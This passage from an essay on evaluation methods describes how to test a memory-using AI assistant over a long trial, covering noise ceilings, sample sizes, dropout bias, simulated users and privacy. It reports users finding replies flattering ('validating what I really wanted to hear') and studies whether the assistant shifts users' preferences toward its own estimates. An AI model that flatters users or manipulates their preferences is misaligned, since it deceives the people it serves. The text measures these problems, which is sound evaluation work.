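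Some of Ruth's judgments should come a week after the assistant acts on a memory, and again at the end of the trial. Each time, she sees what it did and which options it left out, and says whether she would want it to do the same again. One PAIR user described its replies as "validating what I really wanted to hear" but later questioned the behaviour they had encouraged. If the user had rated those replies immediately, they would have counted as successes. Including some actions from weeks without memory would show whether Ruth approves of everything.

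The last check is whether corrections persist. When Ruth says she wanted blunt answers for only one evening, the researchers test the correction in new conversations after a day, a week and a month, and again whenever the system rewrites her profile. Six PAIR users said the agent had taken in their feedback, while nine said that corrections hadn't lasted or that they had stopped making them. Fewer corrections can therefore mean that users have given up. The researchers should also check that a correction doesn't change unrelated answers. If Ruth asks for gentler answers about her health, her recipes shouldn't become longer.

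### The ceiling set by noise

Suppose Ruth picks the cheapest train 90% of the time, and nothing the assistant could know explains the exceptions. The best it can do is to predict the cheapest train every time, which will be right 90% of the time. Two of her own choices agree if both are the usual one or both are exceptions:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

So if the assistant predicted each choice by copying an earlier one, it would be right only 82% of the time.

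| How often a user gives the usual answer (the best possible accuracy) | How often two of the user's answers agree |
|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 70% | 58% |

Whether 70% accuracy is good depends on how consistently the person answers. For Ruth, it is halfway between guessing, at 50%, and the best possible score of 90%. But no assistant could score higher than 70% for someone who gives their usual answer only 70% of the time.

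Researchers can measure how often two answers agree, then work backwards to the ceiling:

ceiling = ½ · [1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)]

This formula assumes that a user is equally consistent on every question. If Ruth is certain about half the questions and answers the rest at random, her repeated answers agree 75% of the time. The formula gives a ceiling of 85%, but the true ceiling is 75%. In general, for choices between two options, the ceiling lies between the agreement rate and the formula's estimate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people's repeated comparisons agreed 68% of the time, so the ceiling is probably between 68% and 80%. The prediction model's 72.8% accuracy may therefore be close to the limit.

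Some researchers divide a model's accuracy by people's own consistency. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) used survey answers from more than 2,000 people to build models of them, and the models' accuracy reached 87% of the test-retest benchmark. Dividing by consistency adjusts for noise in people's answers, but the score can exceed 100%. A perfect predictor of Ruth's train choices would have an accuracy of 0.90, and her consistency is 0.82, so it would score 110%.

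Retests also help separate noise from drift. Suppose people's answers agree 82% of the time within a week but only 75% of the time six months apart. If a preference has reversed, the old and new answers agree only 18% of the time. If a share d of preferences has reversed, overall agreement is 0.82 − 0.64d, which equals 0.75 when d is about 11%. An assistant that stopped learning in January would be wrong about roughly one preference in nine by July, on top of the unavoidable errors from noise.

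### How many people would it take?

Suppose the company wants to know whether using memory raises the share of the assistant's actions that users later endorse from 70% to 75%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard formula for the number of independent judgments in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

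The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

Judgments from the same person aren't independent, because some people approve of nearly everything and others are hard to please. If each person gives m judgments with a correlation of 0.2, the company needs 1 + (m − 1) × 0.2 times as many judgments as it would if they were independent. With 20 judgments each, that is 4.8 times as many, or about 6,000 from 300 people.

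| Judgments per person | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 450 |
| 20 | 300 |
| 100 | 260 |

Asking each person 100 questions instead of 20 reduces the number of participants needed by only about 40 per group, and the extra questions would probably make more than that many drop out. If 40% of participants drop out, the company has to recruit 500 people per group, or 1,000 in total.

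Using random weeks without memory requires far fewer people, because the company can compare each person's answers with memory to the same person's answers without it. With ten judgments of each kind per person, about 100 people would be enough, assuming that everyone benefits equally and that one week doesn't affect the next. If the benefit typically differed between people by 15 percentage points, the company would need about 170. But these weeks can't reveal slow changes in what people want, because a change in Ruth's preferences would carry over into her weeks without memory, so the company still needs the two larger groups to detect such changes.

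### Who moved toward whom?

Suppose Ruth rates her liking for blunt answers at 3 out of 10 in baseline surveys, while the assistant's early estimate is 7. Six months later, her rating and the estimate are both 6. The estimate is now exactly right, but mostly because her rating rose by three points while the estimate fell by only one.

This doesn't prove that the assistant changed her, because her later rating could have moved toward the assistant's estimate without its influence. She might have come to like bluntness for another reason, such as a new manager at work. Or her baseline ratings might have been too low by chance, and the assistant's estimate closer to the truth. Repeating the baseline survey makes this second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

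The group whose assistant never uses its user model shows how much movement to expect without that influence. If people in that group who start with a similar gap move one point toward their assistant's hidden estimate, then acting on the user model accounts for about two of the three points in Ruth's group. This is an average across many people, because nobody can observe how Ruth herself would have changed with the other assistant. The comparison also misses any influence both versions share, such as a blunt tone that everyone gets used to. Detecting that would take a third group that doesn't use the assistant, which *Tailored to you* also lacked.

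The measurements have to come from outside the assistant. Someone else should survey Ruth without showing her the assistant's estimate, and should also record some choices she makes from options the assistant doesn't control, such as a full railway timetable or the shelves of an ordinary supermarket. If she chooses quick dinners from the assistant's list but slow ones from a cookbook, the assistant has changed her choices from its list more than her taste in food.

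The company can test for influence more directly by randomising something harmless. Among people with no clear preference, half could get answers in bullet points and half in paragraphs. If each half prefers its own format six months later, the assistant helped create those preferences. To look for entrenchment, the company could then give everyone a mix of formats for a month and see how long the preferences last.

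Kirk and colleagues ran a similar study of warmth. After four weeks, people with warmer chatbots wanted future AI companionship 5.8 points more, on a 100-point scale, than people with colder ones. The assignment was random, so earlier preferences can't explain the difference. In a separate group who had only one conversation, warmth made no significant difference a month later. The main trial also randomly gave some people a chatbot that could use earlier conversations. This had few effects, though they saw their chatbot as slightly more like a friend.

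### Simulated users

A language model can simulate six months of a user's interactions in a few hours, which avoids the problem of human participants getting bored or dropping out. *PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) created 1,500 simulated users. Their age, background and other demographic details came from real people in PRISM, but a language model invented their preferences. One model then played the user and another scored the assistant. This kind of test is good for finding obvious faults, such as a user's correction being lost when the system rewrites its notes.

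Simulated users match the preferences of a group much better than those of a particular person. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants. Across all participants, its rankings of the four models closely matched the human ones. But it picked a given person's favourite only 40.1% of the time when it read that person's actual conversations, and 32.3% when it held its own. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People's own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. A newer model might do better, but a company would have to check this against real people.

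The choice of simulator can also change the result. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) that an agent's success rate on shopping tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. That is nearly twice the improvement the six-month trial is designed to detect. Simulated users were also less accurate stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

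Replacing only the human judge with a language model has similar risks. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four language models predicted whether real users would be satisfied with parts of a personalised research report. They did no better than always giving the more common answer. Simulated users also can't show whether an assistant changes what people want, because any change in a simulated user's preferences comes from the software that runs it.

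### People who leave

In *Tailored to you*, 9.75% of the people who completed the first session dropped out before the fifth. Five of the 24 people who signed up for PAIR withdrew, and 11% of participants in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues didn't finish. The assumption of 40% dropout over six months is a cautious guess. Participants in all three studies were paid, and unpaid users might leave sooner.

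People often leave a trial because the assistant serves them badly, which biases the results in its favor, whereas losing people at random only makes the results less precise. Suppose 500 people start, and the 300 who finish endorse 75% of the assistant's actions. If the 200 who left would have endorsed 55%, the figure for all 500 is 67%. An assistant could even appear to improve each month just because its least satisfied users keep leaving.

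Since the surveys are separate from the assistant, the company can keep sending them to people who have stopped using it. It should count those people in the group it first assigned them to, and ask everyone who leaves for their main reason. If it can't reach them, it should publish a range of results based on different assumptions about how they would have answered.

### Privacy and what to publish

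Six months of conversations would reveal a lot about Ruth, and also about her sister, patients and colleagues, who never agreed to take part. Sumida and colleagues released their full set of diary conversations with the users' consent, after removing names and other identifying details. They had told participants to share only what they would be comfortable making public, and let them withdraw during the first month, which one did. These protections are sensible, but people who expect strangers to read their diary will probably leave out some of what they would normally tell an assistant.

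A company could avoid this by keeping the conversations private and releasing only the results. The researchers mostly need to know what the assistant predicted, what Ruth chose and whether she later endorsed the outcome, not what she said about her shift. Participants should be able to see the notes the assistant keeps during the trial and remove their data afterwards, even if they are in the group where the assistant never uses the notes. Clear consent is especially important for hidden notes. *Causal Memory Policy* cites research in which most users of ChatGPT's memory found that it hadn't kept what they expected.

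Before the trial, the company could publish its questions, its planned analysis and the smallest difference it would count as an improvement. Afterwards, it could report prediction accuracy alongside the noise ceiling, separately for facts, style, tastes and values. It could also report the share of actions that users endorsed a month later, with and without memory, and the share of corrections that still held after a day and after a month. It should also report how far users in each group moved toward the assistant's estimates, and how many people left the trial.

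Averages can hide users the assistant serves badly, so the company should also publish results for the tenth of users whose preferences the assistant predicted worst, relative to each user's own ceiling. Some people will fall in the bottom tenth by bad luck, so the company should identify those users using results from one half of the trial and report their results from the other half. For small groups, such as speakers of a less common language, it may have to combine results or leave them out to avoid identifying anyone. Outside researchers could check the figures on the company's computers without taking the records away.
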